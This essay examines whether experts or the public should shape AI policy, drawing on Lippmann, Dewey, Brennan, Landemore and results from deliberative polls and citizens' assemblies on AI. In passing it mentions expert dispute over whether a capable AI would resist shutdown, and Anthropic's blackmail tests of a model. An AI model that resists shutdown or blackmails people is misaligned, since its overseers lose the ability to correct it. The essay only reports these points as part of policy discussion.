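Suppose a government is considering a six-month delay for safety tests on a new AI system. Everyone agrees that the delay would postpone new medicines and lead to 1,000 deaths. They also agree that it would reduce the chance of an accident that kills a million people by 0.05 percentage points, which would prevent 500 deaths on average. Someone who wants the fewest deaths on average would oppose the delay. Someone who considers deaths in a single catastrophe more than twice as bad as the same number of separate deaths would support it. An AI researcher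 can correct their estimates but has no special authority to choose between their values.

An engineer who calls a system safe has estimated how likely it is to cause harm and has also decided that the harm is small enough to accept. The word "safe" often hides that decision. A legislator could ask for the estimate and leave the decision to elected representatives.

Some demands require very little technical knowledge. In Rutgers University's August 2026 survey, *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, 76 per cent said that employers should disclose when AI evaluates workers or job applicants, and fewer than 6 per cent disagreed. An applicant can reasonably want to know whether software rejected her without knowing how the software works. But if she wants a law that also requires an explanation for the rejection, she needs an expert to tell her whether that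 explanation would be reliable.

### Lippmann and Dewey

The American journalist Walter Lippmann made the classic case against relying on public opinion. In *Public Opinion* (1922), he argued that people respond to simplified pictures of a world too large for them to observe. He wanted independent experts to gather facts for officials. In *The Phantom Public* (1925), he wrote that ordinary citizens could not work out policies themselves, but could judge whether the people in charge were following fair rules and support their opponents if they were not.

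Lippmann wanted experts to inform decisions and others to make them, because he thought experts would lose their impartiality if they had a stake in the outcome. On that view, experts should advise on AI policy but not set it, and an independent institute that tests AI models is better placed to advise a government than the companies that sell the models.

The philosopher John Dewey accepted much of Lippmann's diagnosis but replied in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927) that experts cannot identify the public's problems on their own. He compared them to a shoemaker, who knows best how to repair a shoe but has to learn from the wearer where it pinches. Warehouse workers may not know how software calculates their targets, but they know the targets leave them no time to go to the toilet. Dewey also warned that experts cut off from the public would develop interests of their own. He proposed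 improving public discussion and the reporting of research.

The University of Wisconsin-Madison (2026) found that Democrats and Republicans differ in how much they trust scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. A policy that rested only on scientists' authority would therefore also start with less support in one party than in the other.

### Giving informed people more say

The philosopher Jason Brennan goes further than Lippmann in *Against Democracy* (2016), arguing that citizens have a right to competent government, much as a defendant has a right to a competent jury. A jury that ignored the evidence would wrong the defendant even if it reached its verdict by majority vote. Brennan thinks that badly informed voters similarly wrong their fellow citizens, because the resulting laws bind everyone. He considers several forms of "epistocracy", or rule by the knowledgeable, such as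 giving extra votes to people who pass a test.

One objection is that people who pass such a test would not be typical of the public. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people with high incomes, more education and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference than others for safety over innovation, and a stronger preference for government over technology companies. Giving these people extra votes could change AI law to reflect their interests as well as their knowledge.

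One of Brennan's proposals tries to avoid this. Everyone would vote, take a short quiz and give details such as income and occupation. Statisticians would then estimate how the whole population would vote if everyone had scored well on the quiz. Suppose that among well-informed people, 50 per cent of office workers and 70 per cent of manual workers support an AI bill, and that four-fifths of the well-informed do office work and the rest do manual work. A vote limited to the well-informed would give the bill 54 per cent. If half of all citizens do office work and half do manual work, the estimate for an informed public would be 60 per cent.

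The method assumes that manual workers who scored badly would come to agree with those who scored well if they learned the same facts. They might not, because the two groups may also differ in values or in experiences that the questionnaire missed. If AI companies or the Future of Life Institute wrote the quiz, their choice of questions could also determine whose opinions counted as informed.

### What numbers and diversity can do

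The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues in *Democratic Reason*, published in 2013, that a large and varied group can make good decisions even if its members know little individually. Part of her case comes from a theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It concerns a vote between two options, one of which is correct. If 101 people vote independently, and each is right with probability p, a correct majority needs at least 51 of them to be right:

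chance of a correct majority = the sum, from k = 51 to 101, of C(101, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(101 − k)

Here C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose which k voters are right. The table shows what happens when the number of voters, their accuracy or their independence changes:

| Who votes | Chance of a correct majority |
|---|---|
| 101 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | 84% |
| 1,001 independent voters, each right 55% of the time | 99.9% |
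| 101 independent voters, each right 45% of the time | 16% |
| 101 voters, each right 55% of the time, 21 of whom copy one source | 58% |
| 101 voters who all copy one source that is right 55% of the time | 55% |
| 5 independent experts, each right 70% of the time | 84% |

A majority vote among 101 people who are each right 55 per cent of the time is about as reliable as one among five experts who are each right 70 per cent of the time. But if people are slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a larger electorate is more likely to make the wrong decision. Brennan raises this objection because he thinks voters share systematic errors. In the Searchlight survey, for example, more Americans thought that ChatGPT looked up its answers in a database than chose the correct explanation, and asking more people would only have confirmed the wrong answer.

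Shared sources can make a majority much less likely to be right. When 21 of the 101 voters take their answer from the same source, such as a popular podcast or chatbot, they all vote the same way. If the source is wrong, at least 51 of the other 80 voters must be right for the majority to be right, which happens only about 7 per cent of the time. Experts face the same problem if they studied together, read the same papers or work for the same few companies.

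Landemore therefore relies on diversity as well as numbers, because people with different backgrounds are less likely to make the same mistake. She draws on work by the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed mathematically that a varied group of problem-solvers can outperform a group of the best individual ones, since the best may all think alike and get stuck at the same point. For example, a team of excellent programmers might overlook that many people who claim benefits share a phone, while a claimant would notice at once that the new chatbot can't tell them apart. However, the result depends on strong assumptions, including that people recognise a better solution when somebody proposes it. That assumption is plausible when people are fixing a faulty chatbot, but much less so when they are judging a disputed forecast of catastrophe.

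Condorcet's theorem also assumes that the question has a correct answer, and nobody has measured how often voters choose correctly on questions of AI policy. If people disagree only about how much risk to accept, a vote can show which view has more support but not which is right. Landemore favours letting randomly chosen citizens study a question together before they decide. Studying it could make each of them more accurate, but people who hear the same speakers and talk to one another no longer judge independently.

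## Public deliberation on AI policy

Since 2023, companies, governments and universities have brought together groups of ordinary people to study questions about AI and then give their opinions, much as Landemore recommends.

Deliberation here means weighing the reasons for and against a proposal with people who may disagree, before forming an opinion. An ordinary poll records the answers people give when the pollster contacts them, including non-attitudes, which are answers from people who have no real opinion. In a consultation, anyone can send in a view. For example, the Finnish foundation Sitra and the company Reaktor invited all Finns to propose rules for AI in public services. Sitra's *Summary* reports that participants proposed more than 560 statements, of which the organisers accepted 171. A consultation collects ideas, but only from people who care enough to reply. Speakers in a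 debate hear the other side, but they are trying to persuade an audience rather than make up their own minds.

### How a deliberative poll works

The political scientist James Fishkin, who directs Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, developed the deliberative poll in 1988. It has five steps:

1. A polling company recruits a sample that resembles the population and asks its members for their opinions.
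2. Participants receive a briefing with background facts and arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups, where a moderator gives everyone a chance to speak, and choose questions for experts.
4. Experts who disagree with one another answer the questions in front of all the groups.
5. Participants answer the original survey again.

The groups don't have to agree on anything. Citizens' panels and assemblies also choose people by lot, but they are usually smaller, meet for longer and write joint recommendations.

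Some participants don't study the briefing closely. Organisers told participants in Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers* not to worry if they hadn't read it all, and played a video version, about five minutes long, before each session.

Opinions can also change because of a news story or by chance. Organisers therefore survey a control group, whose members don't deliberate, at the same two times:

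effect of deliberation = change among participants − change in the control group

Stanford's lab held a forum on chatbots with Meta in October 2023. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports how people rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly support). One proposal would let people use a chatbot to help with their relationships without telling the other person. Support fell from 4.44 to 3.99 among Brazilian participants and rose from 4.84 to 5.12 in the Brazilian control group. The estimated effect was the difference between these two changes, −0.73.

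The German result for the same proposal is harder to interpret. Participants hardly changed, from 3.16 to 3.04, but the control group fell from 3.88 to 3.31. The estimated effect of deliberation on support is therefore +0.45 and statistically significant, but this may only be because the control group's first answers were unusually high by chance.

Even a perfect control group can show only that deliberation changed people's opinions, not whether it improved them. If a one-sided briefing misled participants, the comparison would show that their opinions changed, but not that they had been misled.

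### The Meta forum and the Belgian panel

The 2023 forum had 1,545 participants in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, and 1,108 people in the control groups. Hewitt and colleagues later used its American results as the benchmark for judging chatbots' influence. Meta sponsored the forum, according to the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which helped design it. Meta also chose the countries, and an advisory committee vetted the briefing and provided many of the experts.

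Chang and colleagues compared participants with the control group on 36 proposals in each country, which makes 144 comparisons. Thirty were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about seven. Only four of the 30 were in the United States, where chance would produce about two. The clearest pattern concerned whether chatbots should use a person's past conversations. The table shows the effect of deliberation on support, with an asterisk if it was statistically significant:

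| Chatbots should use past conversations | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even if the user is not informed | −1.15* | −0.46 | −0.49* | −0.60* |
| If the user is informed and can see and delete them | +0.57* | +0.33 | +0.99* | +0.51* |

Chang and colleagues also emphasise that more participants in every country came to think AI had a positive impact. In the United States, the share rose from 50 to 54 per cent. But they compared participants with the control group only on the proposals, so something other than deliberation may explain this rise.

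The forums' effect on Meta's decisions is unclear. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (Broxmeyer, 2024), Meta's governance director promised to share the results and hold more forums. Meta told Democracy Technologies that its commitment was "very real" but that it was still working out how to use participants' contributions.

The Belgian foreign ministry commissioned a citizens' panel in 2024, while Belgium held the presidency of the Council of the European Union. The presidency's report, *A Citizens' View of Artificial Intelligence Within the EU* (2024), describes how three consultancies sent 16,200 letters, received 1,170 positive replies and selected 60 people, who met over three weekends. The organisers began by demonstrating 15 AI applications instead of giving a standard briefing. Members then chose the themes, and guest speakers responded to them.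 The organisers deliberately did not explain how AI works, partly because technical details would soon be out of date. The members nevertheless concluded that the public needed to understand where AI systems get their data and how companies train them.

The panel wanted AI to help workers without replacing them, and it wanted humans to stay involved in decisions. Members' average trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 on a five-point scale, and their agreement that AI threatened employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. The organisers call this proof that panels transform attitudes, but they report no control group. The fall in concern about employment is also surprising because the panel itself warned in its text of rising unemployment and threats to many professions.

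The citizens' panel on AI came too late to influence the European Union's AI Act, because negotiators had already agreed on the text. The organisers acknowledge in *Citizens' panel on AI aims to close gap between citizens and politics*, from the Belgian Presidency of the Council of the EU, that "some distance" remained between the citizens' concerns and the law.

### Deliberation in 2025 and 2026

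In October 2025, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on Colorado's law on software that helps make decisions about matters such as jobs, housing and health care. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. But a working group that included rights and labour groups negotiated changes to the law in 2026. TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026) quotes the governor thanking that group for the agreement.

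The lab's next forum, in November 2025, was about AI agents, which carry out tasks for their users. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that 503 people in the United States and India took part in the forum, a collaboration with Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Academics and non-profit organisations, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, vetted the briefing. Participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical or financial ones, but became more open to these uses if the user had to approve each final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) repeats these findings but mentions no product decision that followed.

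Meta also worked with the lab on forums about AI-powered wearable devices, with 300 participants in the United States and 250 in India. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables*, participants in both countries wanted users to control when the devices collect data. Americans preferred to let individuals decide how to use the devices in public, while Indians slightly preferred government rules.

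Two recent assemblies were not organised by AI companies. In November 2025, the EPFL AI Center brought together 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland for four days. Its *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) lists their 20 proposals, which include a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. In Snohomish County, Washington, 40 randomly selected residents spent three weekends discussing how the county government should use AI. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that they approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. This assembly may be more likely to affect a decision than one that addresses "society" in general, because the county itself raised the question and can change its own practices.

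### Which errors deliberation can correct

Deliberation can teach people facts they didn't know. In the 2023 Meta forum, the share of American participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose from 34 to 50 per cent, and the share of German participants rose from 40 to 60 per cent. Fewer people answered "don't know", which suggests that many were learning something new rather than giving up a firm misperception. But only 37 per cent of the American participants could identify how chatbots work after the forum, up from 30 per cent before it.

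New facts can also change opinions about policy. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* summarizes a deliberative poll, run with a control group, on using AI to help resettle refugees, move welfare recipients into work and decide on parole. Participants became more supportive after learning about these uses. But information doesn't always increase support. Participants in the Meta forum turned against the use of past conversations without the user's knowledge.

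That result also suggests deliberation helps people notice trade-offs. A chatbot that remembers past conversations may give better answers, but it also needs to store private information. After discussing this, participants distinguished more sharply between using past conversations with and without the user's knowledge. An ordinary poll only on whether chatbots should remember conversations would not have measured that distinction.

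Deliberation is less likely to correct errors in the briefing. If the briefing exaggerates how reliable safety tests are, all participants may make the same mistake. Participants also can't resolve disputes that divide experts. If they heard Hinton and Mitchell disagree about whether a capable AI would resist shutdown, they might side with the better speaker.

Facts about AI can also change soon after people deliberate. For example, a panel that discussed Anthropic's blackmail tests in April 2026 would have missed the company's announcement a month later that it had fixed the behaviour.

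### Group polarisation

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein warns that discussion can make people more extreme. In group polarisation, members of a group that already leans one way end up leaning further that way. They mostly hear arguments for the side they favour, and they may want to impress the others.

Sunstein tested this in Colorado in 2005 with David Schkade and Reid Hastie. They put 63 people into small groups, some in liberal Boulder and others in conservative Colorado Springs, to discuss climate policy, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions. The Boulder groups became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and the views within each group became more alike.

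Deliberative polls have some protection against this. Organisers mix people with different views, the briefing includes arguments that group members might not raise, and nobody has to agree on a verdict. In the 2023 Meta forum, people who had used chatbots and people who hadn't generally moved closer together. But some other gaps widened. In Brazil, the difference between men's and women's support for humanlike chatbots grew from about 7 points to 14.

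These comparisons don't directly test Sunstein's claim, because polarisation happens within each discussion group. If one group moves from an average of 7 to 8 and another from 3 to 2, both have polarised, but their combined average is still 5. Organisers would need to publish each group's average to reveal this. Citizens' panels may be more vulnerable to polarisation than deliberative polls because their members must approve a joint text. The Belgian panel approved all nine of its messages almost unanimously.

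### Who takes part

A small sample can easily miss a real change in opinion. Suppose the change in people's answers on a 0-to-10 scale has a standard deviation of 3. The margin of error for the effect of deliberation is then:

1.96 × 3 × √(1/participants + 1/people in the control group)

The margin is about 0.48 for the Americans in the Meta forum, with 393 participants and 238 people in the control group. For Colorado, with 52 participants and 67 controls, it is about 1.09, almost twice the largest American effect in the Meta forum.

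An assembly of 40 people can produce useful arguments and proposals, but it can't measure public opinion precisely. Software that moderates discussions could make much larger samples affordable. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* examines whether such software can have the same effects as in-person meetings. It also mentions an earlier proposal by Fishkin and Bruce Ackerman for an entire country to deliberate in small groups before an election.

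Self-selection is harder to fix. The Swiss organisers wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen people, but only 734 completed the questionnaire and 177 of those volunteered for the assembly. The volunteers were more likely than other respondents to have a university-level education and less likely to be on the political right. The organisers chose the final 40 by a weighted draw, which partly corrected such differences.

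The draw could not correct for differences between people who replied and the nearly 90 per cent who didn't. The organisers suspect that the technical subject put off some people who felt they knew too little about AI. If so, the assembly missed people who might have learned the most from it. The Belgian organisers tried to reduce this problem by paying members €320, providing childcare and sending half their letters to people in poorer circumstances. These measures probably helped, but fewer than one in 13 people who received a letter signed up.

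### Sponsors and governments

*Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines projects that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. A company can influence such a project by choosing the questions, even if it gives no one false information. The 2023 Meta forum, for example, left out legal liability. An outside committee that only checks the briefing for balance may not notice what is missing from the agenda.

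Governments have interests too. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) observed the Belgian panel and a European one on virtual worlds. They argue that the organisers' framing led citizens to support existing policy, which technology companies had influenced. The Belgian oversight committee included a Microsoft employee, and the panel, like the European Union, wanted more investment in European AI. But members may have sincerely agreed with that policy, and they also called AI monopolies a possible danger to democracy. The observations show how the framing could have influenced the panel, but testing whether it did would require a second panel with different organisers.

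A university that organises an assembly may also benefit from its recommendations. The Swiss assembly, organised by a research centre, recommended long-term public funding for research. The members might have wanted this anyway, since universities were the most trusted institutions in the survey before the assembly. Still, a funder with no stake in the recommendations would remove the doubt.

Governments can also ignore the result. Many British politicians seem willing to listen, however. Carnegie UK's *Poll reveals politicians' attitudes toward initiatives like citizens' juries* (2026) found that 64 per cent of members of Parliament had worked with a citizens' assembly or similar body or would consider it. But significant minorities of politicians thought such bodies could duplicate the work of elected representatives. This concern has some merit, because the members of an assembly are not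 elected.

One solution is to have the assembly make a proposal and let all citizens vote on it. British Columbia did this with electoral reform in 2005, when 58 per cent voted for the assembly's proposal, just short of the required 60. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly, independent of governments and AI companies, to consider how fast to develop advanced AI. Independence could protect the assembly from sponsors' influence, but governments and companies would still have to carry out its recommendations.

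### A design for a dispute over testing

Suppose a parliament is considering a law requiring developers to let an independent institute test their most capable models before release. People disagree about facts, such as whether the tests would catch dangerous models, and about how much delay to accept for greater safety. The organizers of a deliberative poll could ask participants about each separately.

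Parliament would pay for the poll. A committee with equal numbers of supporters and opponents of the law would write the briefing, and would include both versions of any statement its members couldn't agree on. Each figure would have a date, and the committee would recheck them all in the week before the event. Organisers would recruit 1,200 people by random invitation, then randomly assign half to deliberate and half to the control group. With the same assumptions as before, the margin of error would be about 0.34 points, though somewhat larger in practice because members of the same discussion group influence one another.

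The briefing would divide the dispute into separate questions:

| Question | Kind | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| How often have outside tests found dangers that developers missed? | Past record | The testing institute, with its evidence |
| What share of dangerous models would the tests catch? | Forecast | Experts who disagree, each giving a range |
| How long would the tests delay a release? | Forecast | Developers and testers |
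| How much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk? | Value | Participants |
| Who should bear the cost if the institute wrongly holds back a safe model? | Value | Participants |

Experts might not agree on the forecasts, so the final survey would ask participants whether they would support the law in each of four situations. The percentages here are invented:

| | Tests catch 20% of dangerous models | Tests catch 80% of dangerous models |
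|---|---|---|
| One-month delay | 52% support | 81% support |
| Six-month delay | 31% support | 63% support |

The survey would also ask which situation participants expect. One participant might oppose the law because she expects the tests to catch only 20 per cent of dangerous models, but support it if they caught 80 per cent. Better evidence about the tests could change her mind. Someone who opposes the law in all four situations probably has a different reason, such as believing that the government should not control what companies release.

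The answers would remain useful if the facts changed. If the first year showed that the tests took six months and caught few dangerous models, legislators could see that only 31 per cent of participants had supported the law under those conditions. Before the event, parliament would promise to debate the results by a fixed date and explain any decision that went against them.
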